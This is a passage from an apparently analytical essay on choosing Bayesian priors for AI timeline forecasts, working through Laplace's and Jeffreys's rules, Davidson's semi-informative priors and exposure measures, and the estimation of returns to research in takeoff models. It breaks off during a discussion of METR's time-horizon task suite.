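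His starting point is Laplace's rule of succession. Treat each year as a trial that succeeds with an unknown chance p, and put a flat prior on p. After N failures, the chance that the next trial also fails is (N + 1)/(N + 2). By 2020 there had been 64 failures, so the chance of 16 more in a row is

65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81,

which leaves a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. With the Jeffreys prior for a yes-or-no trial, Beta(1/2, 1/2), he gets 11%. The formulas for a constant rate give nearly the same answers, 20% and 10.6%, if one sets T = 64 and t = 16.

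Davidson rejects both numbers because of what the same priors imply about 1956. Each gives a 50% chance that the first year of research would have produced AGI. Over the first ten years, the chance is 91% under Laplace's rule and 82% under Jeffreys's. *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a summary from the AI research organisation Epoch AI, describes this as the forecast that the people at Dartmouth should have made under these priors. Anyone who knows that ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year would have started with a lower probability, and Davidson points out that this also lowers the forecast today.

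Laplace's figure for the first ten years also depends on the length of a trial. It is 83% if a trial lasts two years and 99% if it lasts a month. Using a rate removes the arbitrary trial length, but the forecasts are still optimistic. After one year without success, a flat prior on the rate gives a 91% chance of success in the next ten years, and the prior λ^(−1/2) gives 70%.

We can also compare the priors by the probability each gives to the record of 64 failures in a row. It is 1.5% under Laplace's rule, 7% under Jeffreys's, and 82% under Davidson's preferred prior, which starts from a chance of 1 in 300 in the first year. The record is therefore more than 50 times as probable under his prior as under Laplace's, and about 12 times as probable as under Jeffreys's. This supports his objection, but it can't show that 1 in 300 is right, because an unbroken run of failures is always most probable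 under the prior that gives success the lowest chance. Starting from 1 in 3,000 would raise the probability of the record to 98%.

### The first-trial probability

Davidson's remedy is to choose the starting chance directly. He calls it the first-trial probability, the probability that the first unit of effort succeeds. A second number, the virtual successes, controls how quickly failures lower it. If the first-trial probability is 1/N and there are v virtual successes, then after n failures the chance that the next trial succeeds is

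1 / (N + n/v)

Laplace's rule has N = 2 and v = 1, and Jeffreys's prior has N = 2 and v = ½. With N = 300 and v = 1, the chance of AGI between 2020 and 2036 is 4%, which is the same as applying Laplace's rule with 298 extra years of failure.

With a first-trial probability of one half, moving from Laplace's prior to Jeffreys's cuts the forecast from 20% to 11%. With lower values, the same change in virtual successes matters much less:

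| First-trial probability | 1 virtual success, as in Laplace's rule | ½ virtual success, as in Jeffreys's prior |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 20% | 11% |
| 1/100 | 8.9% | 6.4% |
| 1/300 | 4.2% | 3.6% |
| 1/1,000 | 1.5% | 1.4% |

For a forecaster who accepts a starting chance of 1 in 300, choosing between the two standard priors changes the forecast by less than a percentage point. The starting chance matters far more, and neither rule helps to choose it.

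Davidson uses historical examples to estimate the chance that AGI is achieved in the first year of trying. He lists 11 advances that scientific fields worked towards and achieved, with a median time of 75 years. Because the list leaves out failures, he assumes a 25% chance of success within 100 years, which gives a first-year chance of about 1/300. A more optimistic reading of the same examples, a 50% chance within 50 years, gives 1/50. Transformative technologies have been rare, which suggests less than 1/130. Well-known mathematical conjectures have had roughly a 1 in 170 chance of being settled in any given year, though he doubts that proving a theorem is much like building AGI.

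He settles on a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his central value. (Epoch AI's summary gives the central value as 4%, but that is the resulting forecast for 2036.) He calls all the arguments fairly weak and says that someone could reasonably differ by a factor of three or more in either direction. After also considering measures of effort other than calendar years, he estimates about 8% by 2036, with plausible inputs giving anything from 1% to 18%. The wide range fairly reflects how little such comparisons can establish, but it is still more believable than 1 in 2.

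### A rule that ignores the unit of time

In *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (2022), Jaime Sevilla and Ege Erdil imagine two seismologists with the same record of ten years without an earthquake. Both use Laplace's rule to estimate the chance of an earthquake in the next decade. One treats the past decade as a single trial and gets 33%. The other treats it as ten yearly trials and gets 48%. As the trials get shorter, the answer approaches 50%.

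They require the prior on the rate to be exactly the same function in every unit of time, as Jaynes did with his two observers, and so arrive at 1/λ. After S events in T years, the chance of no event in the next t is then

(1 + t/T)^(−S)

The formula works well when there have been many events. Sevilla and Erdil use the 14 most recent earthquakes of magnitude 8 or more in Chile, which go back to 1906, to calculate a 56% chance of another by the start of 2030. Laplace's rule with yearly trials gives 60%. But when no event has happened yet (S = 0), the formula gives a 100% chance that the next stretch will also be empty, however long it is. Sevilla and Erdil call this absurd and trace it to the improper posterior.

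They fix this by adding one virtual success, which changes the exponent from 0 to −1. The chance of no event is then T/(T + t), so AGI has a 12.5% chance of arriving by 2036, the same as with a flat prior. They support the fix with two other derivations, the limit of Laplace's rule as the trials get shorter and a simplified version of Solomonoff induction. Solomonoff induction gives more weight to hypotheses that shorter computer programs can express, and in this case a wait of k steps gets a weight of about 1/k².

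With this repair, one event leads to the same forecast as none. To fix that, they recommend adding the virtual success whenever the observation period was fixed in advance, which makes the exponent −(S + 1). For every S, this is exactly the forecast from a flat prior on the rate, rather than from the 1/λ prior the argument began with. They acknowledge that the virtual success artificially makes slow rates unlikely and that the rule gives poor guidance when there is reason to expect a long wait.

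The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott's formula also gives 12.5%, without using a rate. It assumes that the present is a random moment in the whole period from 1956 to the arrival of AGI, so the share of the period that has already passed is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. AGI arrives after 2036 only if the 70 years so far are less than 70/80 of the whole, which has a probability of 70/80. That leaves a probability of 10/80, or 12.5%, that it arrives by then. The stranger at the bus stop with regular buses had the same problem, since the wait was equally likely to be anything up to the unknown interval, and the reference prior for that problem gives Gott's formula. The same 70 years without AGI therefore give a reference forecast of 12.5% if the forecaster models the present as a random moment and 6.5% if she models AGI as a countable event with a constant rate.

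2026 is probably not a random moment in this period, because people are more likely to ask when AGI will arrive if it seems close.

### Does the unit of time select a prior?

The two seismologists disagreed about a probability, and they only need a prior that gives them the same posterior. As with Jaynes's two observers, it is enough if their priors are proportional, and any power of λ meets that requirement. Write the prior as λ^(v−1), where v plays the part of the virtual successes. After T empty years, the chance of no event in the next t is

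(T / (T + t))^v

The years appear only as a ratio. Seventy and ten years give the same answer as 840 and 120 months, whatever v is, but the answer depends heavily on v:

| Prior on the rate | Virtual successes v | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| λ^(−0.9) | 0.1 | 1.3% |
| λ^(−1/2) | 0.5 | 6.5% |
| Flat | 1 | 12.5% |
| λ | 2 | 23.4% |
| λ⁹ | 10 | 73.7% |

By choosing v, she can get any forecast strictly between 0 and 100% and still satisfy both seismologists. Sevilla and Erdil's final recommendation is an example, since a flat prior fails their strict condition but still gives answers that don't depend on the unit. It is sensible to require that forecasts not depend on the unit, and this rules out applying Laplace's rule to arbitrary trials, but it leaves open how much weight to give slow rates, which determines the forecast when no events are on record.

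### Giving "never" a probability of its own

All the proper priors discussed so far imply that AGI will arrive eventually, because a rate above zero produces an event sooner or later. A forecaster who thinks AGI may never arrive has to give that possibility a separate probability, which can change the forecast more than the choice between a flat prior and Jeffreys's.

In *Natural Induction*, Berger, Bernardo and Sun (2009) ask how likely it is that all N members of a population share some property, given that n members checked at random all have it. If every possible number of members with the property is equally likely at first, the probability is (n + 1)/(N + 1). With their reference prior, it is about √(n/N). If the population is the 80 years from 1956 to 2036 and the property is the absence of AGI, the chance that AGI arrives in one of the ten unchecked years is 12.3% with the first prior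 and 6.4% with the second, close to the earlier answers.

The reference prior changes if the parameter of interest is whether all members have the property, rather than how many do. It then gives "all" a probability of one half before any data. After 70 years without AGI, the chance that all 80 years pass without it is 99.5%, which leaves 0.5% for AGI by 2036. A forecaster who asks how many of the 80 years will pass without AGI and one who asks whether all of them will could therefore use the same method and the same record and get probabilities of AGI that differ by a factor of more than ten.

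Jeffreys wanted to give scientific laws a starting probability of one half. Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau (2023), in *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession*, explain that under Laplace's rule, a law that has held in n cases has only an even chance of holding in the next n + 1, and no chance of holding forever. In 1932 Haldane gave the law a probability of one half and spread the rest evenly over the alternatives. After n confirmations without an exception, the probability of the law is then (n + 1)/(n + 2). If the law is "there is no AGI", 70 years without AGI raise its probability to 98.6%.

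A 50% prior probability on "never" is far too high for most people who think AGI is possible in principle. Davidson's central case puts 10% on AGI being impossible. The table combines that 10% with three priors on the yearly chance of AGI, treating each year from 1956 to 2026 as a trial. All three are proper, because an improper prior contains an arbitrary constant that wouldn't cancel in a comparison with "never".

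| Prior on the yearly chance, if AGI is possible | By 2036, no weight on "never" | By 2036, 10% on "never" | Probability of "never" after 70 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat (Laplace) | 12.3% | 1.4% | 89% |
| Jeffreys | 6.4% | 2.4% | 62% |
| First-trial probability of 1/300 | 2.6% | 2.3% | 12% |

Allowing a modest chance that AGI is impossible moves the flat prior from the highest forecast to the lowest. The flat prior makes 70 years without AGI very surprising if AGI is possible, so those years count heavily in favour of "never". Under Davidson's prior they are unsurprising either way, and the probability of "never" barely rises. This is another reason to distrust the two standard priors here, since the same modest doubt changes their forecasts by a factor of between two and nine.

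### What the record leaves out

The only fact these calculations use about each year is that AGI did not arrive. Davidson deliberately excluded evidence about how close AI systems are to AGI and how quickly they are improving, which he notes some people consider the most important evidence. When he wrote, he thought leaving it out made his near-term forecasts too high, because the best systems were far less capable than AGI. Systems have improved a great deal since then, and forecasters in 2026 commonly start from what current systems can do and how fast that is changing.

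A forecaster can combine the two approaches by multiplying the odds based on the record of no AGI so far by a factor for the new evidence. The factor is the probability of seeing today's systems if AGI arrives by 2036, divided by the probability of seeing them if it doesn't. If she judges the factor to be 20, the flat prior's 12.5% becomes 74%, the 6.5% from λ^(−1/2) becomes 58%, and the 2.6% from a first-trial probability of 1/300 becomes 35%. With a factor of 5, the three probabilities become 42%, 26% and 12%.

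The forecaster's prior still matters, but so does her judgement of how strongly the evidence favours some arrival years over others. Jeffreys's rule can't supply that judgement because it takes the likelihood as given, and forecasters have no agreed model for how probable today's AI systems would be if AGI were to arrive in a given year.

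## Should an AI timeline count years, researchers or compute?

The 6.5% chance of AGI by 2036 comes from a model in which every year since 1956 had the same chance of success. Far more people work on AI now than in 1956, so a forecaster might prefer to assign the same chance to each year of one person's work. She might instead count compute, the number of calculations used to build AI systems. The quantity she counts is called her exposure measure.

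When no event has happened, the forecast from the Jeffreys prior λ^(−1/2) depends only on how much exposure there has been and how much is still to come:

chance of AGI = 1 − √( past / (past + future) )

With calendar years, the chance is 1 − √(70/80), or 6.5%. For researcher-years she also needs a growth rate. Davidson uses 11% a year, roughly the growth in peer-reviewed AI papers over the two decades before 2019. At that rate, total researcher-years since 1956 would be 2.84 times as large in 2036 as in 2026, which makes the chance 1 − √(1/2.84), or 41%. The prior, the record and the ten-year window are the same in both calculations.

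### Different models, not different parameterizations

Jeffreys's rule was supposed to protect her from this kind of disagreement, but it covers only changes in how she expresses the unknown. Suppose AGI has a constant rate of λ per year. The chance that it hasn't arrived after t years is

e^(−λt)

If it has a constant rate of μ per researcher-year instead, and R(t) is the number of researcher-years so far, the chance is

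e^(−μR(t))

Replacing λ with the average wait 1/λ only relabels the same curves, but counting researcher-years instead of years gives different ones. No value of μ reproduces the curve for any positive λ.

For example, if λ and μ are set so that each model gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving between 1956 and 2026, the model with a constant chance per year gives a 29% chance of arrival by 1991. The model with a constant chance per researcher-year gives 1.7%, because nearly all the research was done after 1991. If AGI has not arrived by 2026, the chance that it arrives in the next ten years is 9% under the first model and 72% under the second.

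The proof of invariance relies on the probability of the data staying the same when the unknown is renamed. Switching from calendar years to researcher-years changes that probability, so the proof doesn't apply. Under Jeffreys's rule, she still gets 41% whether she works with a rate per researcher-year, a rate per researcher-month or the average number of researcher-years needed. Jaynes's argument from two observers doesn't help either, because their watches run at different but constant speeds, while a clock that counts researcher-years runs faster every year.

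### Why Davidson counts percentage increases

When research grows steadily, a constant chance per researcher-year gives almost the same forecast decade after decade. A forecaster who used it would have given AGI a 43% chance within ten years in 1976, 41% in 1996 and 41% in 2016, because each new decade contains almost twice as much work as all the years before it. Davidson objects that even 1,000 years of failure would leave such a forecaster as confident as ever about the next year. The model also concentrates its probability in a short period a few decades after the start, which he thinks is unreasonable for someone deeply unsure how hard AGI is.

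He instead treats each 1% increase in the total number of researcher-years as one trial, so going from 1,000 to 1,010 counts as much as going from 100,000 to 101,000. He supports this choice with a standard economic model of research, which the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995. Let A be the level of AI technology, L the number of researchers and δ a constant. Then

growth in A per year = δ × L × A^φ

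The exponent φ describes how past progress affects new work. If it is positive, earlier discoveries make researchers more productive, and if it is negative, ideas get harder to find. Davidson takes φ to be below 1, because in the twentieth century the number of researchers grew exponentially while technology grew at a roughly constant rate. Dividing by A^φ and adding up over time gives

A = constant × R^(1/(1−φ))

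so each 1% increase in R raises A by a fixed percentage. If φ is ½, for example, doubling the total research quadruples A.

To get a constant chance of AGI from each 1% of research, he must also assume that each 1% increase in A has the same chance of producing AGI. He defends this assumption by saying that his uncertainty about the effort required spans many orders of magnitude, and that breakthroughs don't seem to become more frequent with each successive 1% of progress.

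This assumption doesn't follow from the economic model. Someone could accept the model with φ = ½ and still assume that each absolute unit of A has the same chance. The exposure would then grow as the square of R, and the Jeffreys forecast for 2036 would be 65%.

If each trial is a fixed percentage increase in research, steady growth gives the same number of trials every year, and the forecast returns to 6.5%. This holds whether research grows by 3% or 21% a year, because the growth rate multiplies past and future exposure equally and cancels. The forecast rises if growth speeds up and falls if it slows down.

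### When the count starts

A forecaster also has to decide when to start counting failures. Davidson looks for a date before which the absence of AGI is very little evidence about the chance of success afterwards. He mostly uses 1956, but also considers 2000, roughly when a billion dollars could first buy computing power comparable to a human brain's. The table gives the chance of AGI between 2026 and 2036 for several start dates, measured in calendar years.

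| Start of the count | Reason for the date | Jeffreys prior | First-trial probability of 1/300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Brain-scale computing became affordable | 15% | 3.0% |
| 1956 | AI research began at Dartmouth | 6.5% | 2.6% |
| 1945 | First digital computer | 5.7% | 2.6% |
| 1650 | Philosophers tried to represent thought in symbols | 1.3% | 1.5% |
| 5000 BC | People were already trying to automate work | 0.07% | 0.14% |

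When the trials are years, moving the start from 1956 to 2000 more than doubles the forecast from the Jeffreys prior, because that prior's scale comes entirely from the length of the record. The move barely changes the forecast from a prior with a first-trial probability of 1/300, which is equivalent to starting with 299 years of failure. The start date also hardly matters when the trials are researcher-years, because almost all of them fall after 2000. The Jeffreys forecast is then 41% with a 1956 start and 42% with a 2000 start.

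In the last row of the table, a year in the Bronze Age counts as the same chance to build AGI as a modern year. Davidson instead measures exposure by weighting earlier years by population, economic growth or technological progress. The period from 5000 BC to 1956 then counts as only 139 to 220 modern years, and the Jeffreys forecast becomes 1.7% to 2.3%.

### Davidson's three measures

Davidson converts all his measures into a common unit, in effect a year of research in a typical field. The number of researchers in the United States, adjusted for their effectiveness, grew by an average of 4.3% a year from 1930 to 2014. He chooses the first-trial probability for researcher-years so that a field growing at that rate gets the same forecast as it would under calendar years. A field growing at 11% goes through about 2.5 times as many 1% increases each year, so each of its years counts as about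 2.5 typical ones.

For compute, he counts 1% increases in the size of the largest training run, the process of fitting one AI system to data. To compare compute with research, he uses OpenAI's analysis of ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark. Over seven years, better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given performance 44-fold, or about 5.5 halvings. Total researcher-years roughly doubled in that time, so he treats one doubling of research as worth about five doublings of compute.

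With a first-trial probability of 1/300 and one virtual success, the chance of AGI by 2036 is

future / (299 + past + future)

where past and future are in typical years. This reproduces his results closely:

| What counts as exposure | 1956 to 2020 | 2020 to 2036 | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 64 | 16 | 4% |
| Percentage growth in researcher-years | 159 | 40 | 8% |
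| Percentage growth in compute, largest run costs $100 million in 2036 | 193 | 37 | 7% |
| Percentage growth in compute, largest run costs $100 billion in 2036 | 193 | 69 | 12% |

The growth rate matters here because the 299 typical years don't increase with it. The researcher-year forecast would be 3.2% if AI research had grown 3% a year, and 11% if it had grown 21% a year.

The $100 million figure is now far too low. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in 2023 that training GPT-4 had cost more than that.

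Davidson raises his estimate for compute to 15% by adding methods based on biology. One gives AGI an even chance by the time a training run uses as much computation as a human brain does in 30 years. Another gives it an even chance by the time a run uses as much computation as all animal nervous systems did over the course of evolution. This second method starts counting only at a scale that the largest runs had passed by a factor of about 300 in 2020. Because there have been so few failures since that starting point, its forecast is higher.

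His overall results, for the period from 2020 to 2036, are:

| Exposure measure | Low | Central | High | High, with the count starting in 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| Researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| Compute | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

The central estimates differ by a factor of almost four, while 6.5% and 41% differ by a factor of more than six. This is partly because he never counts absolute researcher-years or compute. If one applies the Jeffreys formula to the size of the largest run itself, even growth to a $100 million run on cheaper hardware gives a 98% chance of AGI between 2020 and 2036.

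### Can the record choose the measure?

A forecaster who can't decide between two measures might compare them by calculating the Bayes factor between their models, given 70 years without AGI.

She can't do this with Jeffreys's prior, because the prior is improper and each model has its own arbitrary constant. If the prior for the yearly rate is c/√λ, the probability of the record is c√(π/70). For researcher-years, it is d√(π/R), where d is a separate constant. Their ratio depends on c/d, which the method doesn't determine.

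Setting both constants to 1 doesn't solve the problem, because the result then depends on the unit. Suppose people have spent a million researcher-years on AI since 1956. If the forecaster counts them singly, the record favours calendar years by 120 to 1. If she counts them in blocks of 100,000, it favours researcher-years by 2.6 to 1. She could instead set each prior equal to the square root of the Fisher information in the whole 70-year record, keeping all constants. Both models then give the record the same value, √π, so it favours neither.

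She could also use the early years to turn each prior into a proper one and test the models on the rest. The record then always favours calendar years, but the strength of the evidence depends on where she splits it:

| Last year used to make the priors proper | Chance of no AGI from then to 2026, counting years | Counting researcher-years | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | 53% | 6.9% | 7.8 |
| 1996 | 76% | 21% | 3.6 |
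| 2016 | 93% | 59% | 1.6 |

This is some evidence against a constant chance per researcher-year, but nobody has a good reason to pick one row over another.

Davidson can weigh his measures because his priors are proper, so each gives the record a definite probability. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, percentage growth in researcher-years gives 64 years of failure a probability of 65%, compared with 82% for calendar years. If both measures start with a weight of one half, the second ends up with

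65 / (65 + 82), or 44%.

He shows that keeping the weights fixed would be inconsistent. Suppose a button is equally likely to be one that makes a sound with probability one half on every press or one that never makes a sound. The chance of at least one sound in three presses is 44%. Someone who kept her weights at 50:50 after each silent press would calculate 58%, which contradicts her belief that there is a 50% chance the button never makes a sound.

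To reach his overall estimate of 8% by 2036, he initially puts 30% on each measure and the rest on AGI being impossible, then updates those weights using the record so far. He calculates that the estimate would fall to 4.6% if AGI had not arrived by 2025, which it had not.

The updating changes these weights only a little, so the result depends mostly on the first-trial probability and the starting weights, which he sets by intuition. His priors are proper because he gave them a scale, using the history of other technologies and the typical growth of research. Epoch AI notes that those historical comparisons and the upward adjustments from the other measures matter most in his framework. The lack of AGI so far can lower the weight of a measure that led him to expect AGI long ago. For example, the weight of a measure that treats a doubling of compute as equal to a doubling of research falls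 from 50% to 23%. The lack of AGI provides little evidence about measures that implied a long wait.

### An empirical question

A defender of Jeffreys's rule can reasonably reply that the rule isn't meant to choose the exposure measure, which is part of the model the rule starts from. Whether discoveries depend on elapsed time, people or machines is a question about how research works, and a prior meant to express ignorance shouldn't build in an answer. Historical data could help answer it, and Davidson suggests finding out how many researcher-years other ambitious projects needed. If successes came after similar numbers of years despite very different numbers of researchers, that would support counting years.

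But on that reply, the rule doesn't settle the most important choice, which is whether to count years, researchers or compute. Switching from years to researcher-years changes the forecast for 2036 much more than switching from a flat prior to the Jeffreys prior does.

The chance of success per unit may also not be constant, whichever unit is used. No amount of work in ancient Greece would have produced an electric lamp, because too many earlier inventions were missing. Davidson tests this by supposing that AGI requires several independent achievements, which makes success very unlikely at first. He keeps the chance of AGI in the first 100 years at about 25%. Requiring two achievements then raises his calendar-year estimate from 4.2% to 5.4%, and requiring 100 raises it to 6.9%. The estimates rise because the model moves probability from the early years to later ones. They would fall if he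 also assumed that several achievements were still missing in 2020, a question he deliberately leaves open.

Future exposure also depends on progress. Investors will pay for a $100 billion training run only if earlier systems look promising, so a forecast of rapid growth in compute already includes an assumption about how well AI is going. Davidson acknowledges that his model ignores a similar problem with researchers, since a fast-growing field is itself a sign of success.

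### Who counts as a researcher?

Forecasters who count researcher-years must decide what counts as one, and the sources that Davidson consulted measure different things. Attendance at the largest AI conferences grew by 21% a year from 2011 to 2018, while one count of AI publications grew by only 3% a year over the decade to 2019. If each researcher-year has the same chance of success, the Jeffreys forecast for 2036 is 15% with 3% growth and 61% with 21% growth.

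AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, now do some AI research, including writing code and running experiments. The result depends heavily on whether an hour of an agent's work counts as an hour of research, and on how many agents equal one person. The table assumes that the human workforce keeps growing by 11% a year and varies the amount of research that agents do between 2026 and 2036.

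| Work by agents, 2026 to 2036 | Equal chance per researcher-year | Equal chance per 1% increase |
|---|---|---|
| None counted | 41% | 6.5% |
| As much as people do | 54% | 9.1% |
| Ten times as much as people do | 78% | 16% |

Percentage increases make the forecast less sensitive to the definition, but the most generous assumption still more than doubles it.

Agents also make it harder to separate researchers from compute, because a laboratory with more chips can run more agents. Davidson suggests that future work could define a trial as a 1% increase in L^α C^(1−α), where L is labour, C is compute and α is the weight on labour. A forecaster who used this measure would have to choose α and decide whether an agent's work counts as labour, compute or both.

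## What would these priors be ignorant about in a takeoff model?

When AI agents do AI research, better agents speed up the work that produces still better ones. A takeoff model calculates how fast capability grows from then on. Its most important input is usually the returns parameter r, which is how many times software capability doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. If A is the level of AI software and R is all the research done so far, then

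A = constant × R^r

This is the same economic model that Davidson used to compare researcher-years, with r equal to 1/(1 − φ).

Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* considers what happens when AI does all of the research on a fixed stock of computer chips. The amount of research done each year is then proportional to A. Each doubling of A needs 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the doubling before it, but the AI researchers are also twice as productive. The time a doubling takes, divided by the time the previous one took, is therefore

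b = 2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

If r is exactly 1, every doubling takes equally long, so if the first takes a year, ten take ten years. With the same first doubling, ten take about 25 years at r = 0.8, because each is slower than the last, and 3.3 years at r = 2. When r is above 1, the equations give infinite capability after a finite time. Physical limits would stop the growth before that, but a forecaster who wants to know whether software alone could cause an explosion mostly needs to know whether r is above 1.

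### Inputs without data

Jeffreys's rule and the reference method both need a statistical model that gives the probability of some data for each value of the unknown. Takeoff modellers often don't have one for their inputs. They choose a range for each input, draw a value from each range at random, run the takeoff model, and repeat this many times to get a spread of forecasts. Without a statistical model, there is no Fisher information to calculate and no experiment to learn from, so neither rule gives a prior.

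A log-uniform draw also reflects the modeller's judgement, in this case that r is as likely to be in one tenfold range as in another. Its density is proportional to 1/r, like Jeffreys's prior for timing an event, but nobody has timed anything here. If she allows r to lie between 1/3 and 3, a log-uniform draw gives a 50% chance that r is above 1. A flat draw on r gives 75%, and a flat draw on 1/r, the number of research doublings needed for each software doubling, gives 25%.

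Davidson built his 2023 takeoff model on an earlier framework by Ajeya Cotra. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, he calls that framework's distribution for the compute needed to train AGI its "most subjective factor". According to the model's website, under *Monte Carlo analysis*, the simulations are drawn from Davidson's beliefs, with a median requirement of about 10³⁶ calculations using 2022 algorithms. Half of the simulations reach AGI by 2043. That forecast is now partly outdated because compute and algorithms improved faster than he expected. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), a post by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, reports that updating his model with newer data gives median AGI dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

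Davidson and Tom Houlden based their later estimate of r partly on evidence. According to the AI Futures post, they started from gains in how efficiently AI systems reach the same performance, then raised the estimates to allow for systems also becoming more capable with the same compute. They chose the size of that increase by judgement. They also relied on judgement to estimate the distance between today's software and the best possible software, which determines how long an explosion can last. In a discussion of their paper *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), one of the two said they had asked various people to guess how far efficiency could improve beyond the level of the human brain. He agreed it was "totally fair" to say their simulations should have used a much wider range.

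The AI Futures Project doesn't use r directly in its current model, but it reports b, the ratio between successive doubling times. Its forecasters used r in an earlier model, described in Kokotajlo and Lifland's *Takeoff Forecast* (2025), which put the median time from a superhuman coder to superintelligence at about a year, assuming no growth in training compute. They worked r out from their own guess of how long human researchers alone would need to get from one milestone to the next. Each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the last, which corresponds to an r of about 2.1.

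The December 2025 model instead estimates b from three inputs: how fast AI systems' research taste improves as effective compute grows, how much more a top researcher's taste gets out of each experiment than a median researcher's, and how quickly ideas become harder to find. Research taste is skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. The forecasters used historical data on how fast AI systems had moved through the human range on various measures, but they describe many of the model's inputs as "intuitive guesses". In the median case, improvements in taste alone would make each doubling take 20% longer than the last, but in 38% of simulations the doublings get faster.

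In a 2026 update, the AI Futures Project published new medians for the two taste inputs, influenced by a forthcoming evaluation of AI research taste. The table converts these medians into r, holding the third input at the value that gave 20% in December. The conversion is rough, and each forecaster may have a different view of the third input.

| Forecaster | Improvement in taste | Top researcher relative to median | Implied r | Time for each doubling |
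|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, before the update | 2.1 | 3.7 | 0.79 | 20% longer |
| Lifland, after the update | 2.3 | 4 | 0.92 | 6% longer |
| Halstead | 2.69 | 4.35 | 1.14 | 8% shorter |
| Kokotajlo | 3 | 4 | 1.20 | 11% shorter |

These three colleagues use the same model and have seen much of the same evidence, but their estimates fall on both sides of the threshold. Kokotajlo writes that he "just made guesses about the parameters". The forecasters also say they tried not to look at the results while choosing parameters, in case they unconsciously steered the model towards views they already held. A formula would prevent that steering, but it would need data about taste.

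A range can also settle the question before anyone runs a simulation. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, has eight inputs where the AI Futures model has 33. It describes the ranges as "basically educated guesses" and draws each input independently. People work only on the research tasks that AI can't yet do, a share 1 − f of the total. Research output grows with the power α of their labour per task, L/(1 − f), and β measures how much harder progress becomes as software improves. Once AI does most of the work, the remaining share shrinks roughly like A^(−v), where v describes how quickly better software leads to more automation. Research output then grows like A^(αv), and

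r ≈ αv/β

METR's ranges imply that α is at most 0.35 and v at most 0.67, while β is at least 0.3. The highest possible r is 0.35 × 0.67/0.3, or about 0.78, so no draw produces a software-only explosion. METR deliberately chose conservative assumptions like these. Its median forecast is still that AI will do more than 99% of AI research by late 2032, largely because it expects compute to keep growing.

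METR wanted to test its model on data from before 2026 but considers this infeasible, because AI did too little of the research before 2025. It suggests ways to measure the inputs, such as randomized trials of how much AI speeds up researchers. Such a trial would supply the likelihood that Jeffreys's rule needs, but only for the inputs it measures. A joint Jeffreys prior for all 33 inputs of the AI Futures model would also have trouble with parameters that the data barely constrain.

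### Estimating r from past research

Epoch AI and Davidson and Houlden have both looked for r in the history of software, and both consider a value above 1 possible. The evidence is imperfect and varies from one field to another. An estimate of r is a ratio:

r = doublings of software capability / doublings of cumulative research

Suppose software for some task has doubled in efficiency three times, and researchers can measure this precisely. They estimate that cumulative research doubled twice over the same period, with a standard error of one doubling. The obvious estimate of r is 1.5. But the data do not quite rule out that research barely grew, in which case r would be enormous. With a flat prior on r, the posterior has infinite mass, as it did for climate sensitivity, and the forecaster has to cut it off somewhere.

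When the numerator of r is known precisely, the reference prior is nearly flat on the number of research doublings, so its density on r is roughly proportional to 1/r². The table compares it with flat priors on r.

| Prior | Chance that r is above 1 | Chance that r is above 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Reference prior | 84% | 2% |
| Flat on r, up to 10 | 98% | 0% |
| Flat on r, up to 100 | 99.5% | 78% |

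With the flat prior, the arbitrary upper limit determines most of the answer. The reference prior needs no upper limit, which is an advantage when the denominator is poorly measured.

If instead the research figures were precise and the measure of software progress were poor, the reference prior would be nearly flat on r. A forecaster's starting belief about how productive research is would therefore depend on which of the two was measured more precisely.

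When both measurements have errors, one can divide each by its standard error and use the reference prior derived earlier for a ratio. For three software doublings and two research doublings, each with a standard error of half a doubling, the chance that r is above 1 is 92% under both this prior and Jeffreys's. With standard errors of two doublings, it is 59% under the reference prior and 62% under Jeffreys's. The difference is small even with such poor data, so the choice between the two priors matters much less here than the fact that neither is flat on r.

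Neither prior helps with the most serious uncertainty about the denominator, which is what to count as research. In Davidson's ImageNet comparison, efficiency doubled 5.5 times in seven years, which makes r about 5 if research grew by 11% a year, 2.8 if it grew as fast as conference attendance, and 18 if it grew as slowly as one count of publications. These differences come from the choice of what to count, not from random error, so they don't enter the Fisher information.

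The ImageNet ratio is also mismatched, because it divides progress on one benchmark by work on all of AI. The record covers human researchers, whose experiments used more and more compute, but a takeoff model needs the returns to research by AI systems that may be short of compute for experiments. Measuring the past more precisely wouldn't settle whether its returns apply to those systems.

### Abilities that a test suite can't measure

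The AI Futures Project also uses measurements of what AI systems can already do. One of its methods for estimating when AI will take over coding extrapolates METR's time horizon, the length of task a system completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. This method has data and a statistical model, so Jeffreys's rule applies.

Let H be a system's time horizon and h the time a person needs for a task. METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve, in which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. A simple version is

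p = H / (H + h)

A system with a horizon of one hour then solves half of the one-hour tasks and a fifth of the four-hour ones. For a single task, the log-probability of the result changes with the logarithm of H at a slope of 1 − p after a success and −p after a failure. The average squared slope is p(1 − p). Adding this up over all the tasks in the suite gives the information, and Jeffreys's prior on the logarithm of H is

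prior(log H) ∝ √Σ p(1 − p)

Each term is largest, at one quarter, when the system has an even chance of solving the task, and shrinks towards zero when the task is far too easy or far too hard. For horizons well beyond the longest task, every term is close to zero, and the prior falls like 1/√H.

METR's suite has 228 tasks, of which only 5 take a skilled person 16 hours or longer. Suppose those five take 20 hours each and the other 223 are spread evenly, on a logarithmic scale, between one minute and 16 hours. The table gives the probability that Jeffreys's prior assigns to long horizons before anyone has tested a system. The last column is for a larger suite with the same spacing, whose longest tasks take 2,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work.

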